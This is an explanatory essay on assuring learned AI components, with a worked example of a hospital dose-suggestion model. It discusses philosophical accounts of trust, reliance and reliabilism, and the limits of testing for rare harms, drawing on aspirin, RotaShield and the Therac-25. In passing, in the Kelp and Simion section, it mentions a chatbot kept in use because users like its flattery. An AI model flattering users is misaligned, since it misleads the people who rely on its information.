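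Some of the criticism now comes from inside AI companies. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He thinks alignment is an unsolved scientific problem rather than an engineering task that needs more effort. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct", but argued that practices that worked for 2025 models had become insufficient as models grew more capable. Another OpenAI employee defended gradual deployment as the way the company learned about the dangers.

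Writing a safety case does not by itself answer the criticism. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan find significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed, and want those researchers to learn more from established safety engineering. Habli also co-wrote AMLAS, so at least one of the three thinks that learned components can be assured.

### How much credit to give the model

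Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "assurance credit" for the confidence that an assurance case derives from the learned component itself. This credit ranges from none in a pure dependability case to full in a pure trustworthiness case.

Suppose a hospital model reads patients' notes and suggests drug doses, and the hospital wants no more than one dangerous dose in a million to reach a patient. A conventional program stops 90% of the model's dangerous suggestions by rejecting any dose outside the listed range for the patient's age and weight. The other 10% are within the range but wrong for the patient, such as a normal dose for someone whose kidneys are failing. If the program also checks kidney results from the laboratory, it stops 99%.

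| Credit for the model | Clean test cases needed without a prior | Dangerous doses reaching patients if the guard stops 90% | If the guard stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No limit on errors within the range | No limit on errors the guard cannot see |
| At most 10⁻³ dangerous suggestions | 3,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| At most 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| At most 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

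The hospital can therefore meet its target by claiming 10⁻⁵ for the model with the simple guard, or 10⁻⁴ with the better one. Evidence about the model's training and internals could reduce the testing needed. If it justified 90% confidence that the model makes at most one dangerous suggestion in ten million, the formula that Zhao and colleagues used for cars would cut the 300,000 cases to about 75,000. None of the training checks, probes or audits described above yet supports a figure like 90%.

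The guard's contribution to safety also needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the guard stops at least 90% of the model's dangerous suggestions, the hospital would have to see it stop 29 in a row. To show with the same confidence that it stops at least 99%, the hospital would have to see it stop 299 in a row. If the model makes one dangerous suggestion per 10,000 prescriptions, it would take about three million prescriptions to produce 299. Testers could insert artificial errors instead, but these would have to resemble the model's own.

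If the developer then retrains the model, the hospital may have to withdraw the credit until it has new evidence. The program would still reject every dose outside the listed range, but nothing in the case would limit the model's other mistakes. A pharmacist might therefore have to check each dose in the meantime.

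## Trust, reliance and justified belief in opaque systems

A pharmacist who has to approve the model's doses will probably ask whether to trust it. The word "trust" covers three questions. The first is whether the pharmacist relies on the model, approving its doses without checking them. The second is whether the evidence would justify doing so. The third is whether a person can trust a model in the way they trust a colleague. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a pharmacist may approve every dose from a bad model because they are tired, or recheck every dose from a good one because they are suspicious.

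### How people rely on systems

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, define trust as a person's attitude to a system, trustworthiness as the property of the system that would justify that attitude, and reliance as a decision or action that takes the system's output into account. Overtrust leads people to follow wrong outputs, and disuse means ignoring correct ones.

Peters and Visser report that explanations increased people's trust in AI in some experiments, as many researchers have hoped, but reduced it or had no effect in others. One possible reason for the mixed results is that a good explanation sometimes exposes a mistake, and then the user ought to trust the system less.

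Increasing trust is a poor goal in itself. If a model gets one dose in 100 wrong, a pharmacist who catches every error and one who rejects one dose in 100 at random both accept 99% of doses. Peters and Visser want researchers to measure distrust separately, as the ability to spot reasons not to rely on a particular output.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) add in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that people tend to overestimate the reliability of software that advises them. They consider it an open question whether opaque software makes this worse. A hospital that relies on the pharmacist to stop wrong doses needs to know how many the pharmacist actually stops, and evidence about the model can't show that.

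### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier drew the classic distinction between trust and reliance in 1986. On her account, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, and a person who trusts can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, only relied on his habits, which were so regular that they could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

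*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to argue against the phrase "trustworthy AI". It compares three accounts of trust. In all three, the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent and is vulnerable to its actions. The rational account requires only this and treats trust as a prediction. The affective account adds that the other party acts from goodwill, while the normative account adds that it acts from a commitment to the relationship, and in both of these a failure can be a betrayal.

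AI can meet the conditions of the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes only reliance. AI has no emotions and cannot answer for its actions, so it does not meet the conditions of the other two accounts. He thinks that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages them to see machines as human and diverts responsibility from the companies that build and use it. He mainly criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted trust to extend to the technology as well as to the people and organisations around it.

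Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion define trustworthiness without reference to goodwill. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they hold that something is trustworthy if it is disposed to fulfil its obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. These can conflict, since a company may design a chatbot to inform people and then keep it in use because users like its flattery. Anyone who applies the definition also has to find out how strong the disposition is, which again raises the question of how often the system fails.

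*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* agrees with Ryan that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but allows that people who call a technology trustworthy may be referring indirectly to its makers. An assurance case can do without the word "trustworthy", because a wrong dose harms the patient whether or not anyone feels betrayed.

Ryan's worry about responsibility has more practical weight. But Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, even though they cannot fully explain how the scanners work. If they are right, opacity alone does not excuse anyone from responsibility.

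### Trust as a contract

The security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Asking a friend to post a letter takes interpersonal trust, which relies on knowing the friend's character, while handing it to the postal service takes social trust, which relies on the service's rules, its management and the law. Bloomfield and Rushby think that chatbots invite interpersonal trust because they talk like people, but that only social trust is appropriate for AI.

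In one example, ChatGPT had to imagine being a robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with several bags and reaching for a small child's hand. It explained why it would offer to carry the bags rather than take the child's hand. From a friend, this answer would be good evidence of character, because people know roughly how other people's minds work. Without that knowledge, the answer is one success in one trial, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a failure probability as high as 95%.

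Bloomfield and Rushby use a 2021 paper by Alon Jacovi and colleagues to make social trust precise. In the paper's starting definition, A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interests and A accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. Contractual trust adds the belief that B will keep to a specific contract, which must be explicit when B is an AI system.

Bloomfield and Rushby then translate these terms into engineering terms. The contract is the system's requirements, a breach of it is a hazard, and vulnerability means that a breach leaves the user worse off. Showing that a system deserves contractual trust therefore means assuring its dependability. For the dose model, the contract might be that at most one dangerous dose in a million reaches a patient, which is also the top claim of the hospital's safety case.

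The translation works well for a system with a definite job. A general-purpose model has no such contract, though Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the written principles Anthropic uses in training could serve as one. They would want an assured external guard to enforce that contract, which again requires a specification that a program can check.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a system reasons in a way the user considers sound, and extrinsic trust comes from its observed behaviour, such as test results or a record of use. This resembles the difference between reading the brake computer's program and pressing the pedal 3,000 times.

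The resemblance is imperfect because a reviewer reads the program that will run, while the user of a neural network usually sees an explanation produced by another program. LIME, a common tool, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one case. It might report that sneezing and a headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Durán and Jongsma object that the explaining program may be as opaque as the network and may leave out variables that mattered. Intrinsic trust is therefore justified only to the extent that there is evidence that the explanation matches the network's computation.

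### What official bodies mean by "trustworthy"

Governments use "trustworthy AI" to mean more than AI that rarely fails. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines call for lawful, ethical and robust AI and set seven requirements, which Ferrario and Hatherley summarise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a similar list in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*.

| | EU expert group | NIST |
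|---|---|---|
| Works as required | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Treats people properly | Fairness and non-discrimination; privacy and data governance; social and environmental well-being | Fair, with harmful bias managed; privacy-enhanced |
| Lets people inspect it and hold someone to account | Transparency; accountability; human agency and oversight | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |

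A system can do well in one row and badly in another. For example, a hospital could publish everything about a model that gives one dangerous dose in a hundred. It could also have a very accurate model but no one for injured patients to complain to.

An overall failure rate can hide unfairness. Suppose a tenth of patients have kidney disease, and a model gives a dangerous dose to one in 1,000 of them and to nobody else. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but the risk for patients with kidney disease is ten times higher. To support a limit of one in 10,000 for each of ten groups, testers would need 30,000 cases without a failure in each group, or 300,000 in total. They would also have to choose a definition of fairness, and *Trustworthy AI* notes that some definitions are incompatible.

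The EU's AI Act turned the expert group's principles into legal duties for high-risk systems. Ferrario and Hatherley read the Act as treating a system as trustworthy if it keeps meeting requirements set in advance, in its context of use. This is close to contractual trust. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and sets no general failure rate, so a provider could comply without assuring a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

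### The case for reliability without understanding

Some philosophers deny that justified belief requires understanding. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In one of Goldman's examples, if a reliable espresso machine made a good cup today, it is more likely to make a good cup tomorrow. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

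Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations. No one could follow and check every step of a large simulation, so if justification required that, no one could justifiably believe its results. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing the results of a computational process that yields trustworthy results "most of the time".

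The process must be shown to be reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for this. The first is verification and validation, which compare the program with its mathematics and its results with the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result. The third is the record of past successes and failures with similar methods, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself. Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends or measure how much reliability each source contributes.

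Durán and Jongsma applied the theory to medicine using an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing its results if it is reliable, even though nobody can say how it reached them. But believing a result does not settle what to do. If a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, two doctors may both accept the prediction and put safety first, but treat the baby differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

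Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and makes clear that it requires more than a good score. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos and reported an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one photo from each group, the network would rate the criminal's photo as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán mistakenly takes the score to mean that about 95% of the classifications were right.

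When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the level of guessing. The original network had therefore learned a real difference between the two sets of photos. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach people to read data critically, suggested that the difference was smiling. More photos from the same sources could not have ruled out this explanation.

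Durán rejects the network because no accepted body of knowledge connects facial features with criminality, which depends on laws and social conditions. His version of reliability includes how well a system fits the science of its subject, and whether other researchers can replicate and criticise its results. He still doesn't require anyone to understand the network's internal workings, but he does require knowledge that test scores don't provide. His position is therefore closer to that of the dependability engineers than the slogan "reliability without transparency" suggests.

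### Aspirin and the limits of trials

The most persuasive example for this position comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Because medical theories have often been wrong, he prefers treatments supported by careful trials to those with convincing explanations. Unaided human judgement is not a safe standard either. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London writes that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability to make predictions that statistical methods make better.

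He means randomised trials. If chance decides who gets a drug, the two groups will on average be alike in age, diet and every other factor, including those nobody has thought of. Any difference in outcomes too large to be chance must then come from the drug. A record of use can't establish that a treatment caused the outcome. If doctors remove a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient does well and the diagnosis looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, and not the reliabilists' indicators, can reveal such overtreatment.

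Opaque AI can pass a trial of this kind. In a Swedish study of breast screening, with full detection results published in 2025, radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women, compared with 262 in a similar group screened in the usual way. The radiologists working with AI also did 44% fewer readings. Researchers could draw a conclusion about screening in those clinics with that software without understanding the network.

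But randomisation does not reveal rare harms, because detecting them depends on the number of patients. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, an international guideline recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. By the rule of three, a harm that none of the 1,500 suffers could still affect one patient in 500. If a harm takes a year to appear and none of the 100 suffers it, it could still affect 3% of patients.

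RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, shows that even a trial with thousands of infants can miss a rare harm. Before the United States approved it in 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with one of about 4,600 who did not receive it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Once doctors were giving the vaccine widely, reports of obstruction led to its withdrawal within about 14 months of approval. Later estimates put the extra risk at one or two in 10,000. The next two vaccines were each tested in trials of more than 60,000 infants. If half the infants receive the vaccine, a trial of that size can rule out a harm that affects more than about one in 10,000.

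Medicine tolerates this because a drug's benefit to the patient usually outweighs a small unknown risk, and because regulators can withdraw the drug after the first reports of harm. Monitoring after approval is therefore part of the justification. It is less useful when a single failure can kill hundreds of people, or when a faulty update reaches every hospital on the same night.

Aspirin's history shows that long use and partial understanding of a mechanism can both miss a rare harm. The drug went on sale in 1899, and John Vane largely explained how it worked in 1971, but doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections, only around 1980. Researchers found the link by comparing sick children with similar healthy ones. After warnings about the link, reported American cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from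 1987. This history gives reason to doubt that a few findings about a network's internals can justify claiming a very low failure rate.

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

### Agreement on modest claims, disagreement on rare harms

For modest claims in a stable setting, where Bloomfield and Rushby allow that valid testing may be enough, reliabilists and dependability engineers should agree. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for advising on cancer treatment, whose recommendations matched those of local doctors much less often in South Korea and Denmark than its American reputation suggested. (A mismatch doesn't show which side was wrong.)

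They disagree about very rare harms, partly because being right most of the time doesn't justify the belief a hospital needs. If a model is right about 999 doses in 1,000, a reliabilist can say that a nurse is justified in believing the next dose is right. The hospital needs to justify the belief that no more than one dose in a million is dangerous. An assessor forms that belief from tests and other evidence, so by the reliabilist's own rule the assessor's method must be reliable. Inferring a rate of one in a million from 3,000 clean tests is not a reliable method. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* addresses the related question of what justifies believing that a system is trustworthy, as opposed to believing one of its outputs.

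Reliabilism therefore doesn't contradict the statistical limits of testing. The remaining dispute is about what else can justify confidence beyond what testing supports. A reliabilist could accept a developer's long record, good practices and expert review as reasons to expect very rare failures, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want a component that people thoroughly understand. To settle the dispute in the reliabilist's favour, someone would have to show that such outside indicators have correctly predicted very low failure rates in earlier neural networks, and nobody has. Durán says that his theory offers no "absolute assurances".

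The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, shows how a past record can mislead. Durán counts its poor testing, cryptic error messages and lack of redundant safety mechanisms as signs of unreliability. Some of its software came from earlier machines, including the Therac-20, which turned out to contain a similar fault. Separate hardware interlocks had kept that fault from hurting anyone, so the Therac-20's clean record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but the Therac-25 relied on software instead of interlocks.

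Changed conditions cause a similar problem for a justified belief. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly treats a certain postcode as a sign of severe cancer because of a toxic factory there. If the factory closes, the program may go on overdiagnosing people from that postcode. People's habits can also go out of date. In 1989, pilots of a Boeing 737-400 smelled smoke and shut down the right engine, and 47 people died in the crash that followed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the pilots knew earlier 737s, on which smoke in the cabin would have indicated a fault in the right engine. On the 737-400 it indicated a fault in the left engine, which had failed.

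Critics have asked reliabilists what should happen when a doctor and a system disagree. If only reliability matters, the doctor should follow whichever is right more often. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds that computational reliabilism cannot yet resolve such conflicts. Suppose a system is right about 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor about 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 14% of patients, and the doctor is right in about a third of those cases. Always deferring to the system would produce fewer errors than always overruling it, but it would discard all of the doctor's correct objections.

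A doctor who knows that the system tends to miss failing kidneys may do better than one who follows either rule, but only until an update changes the system's weaknesses.
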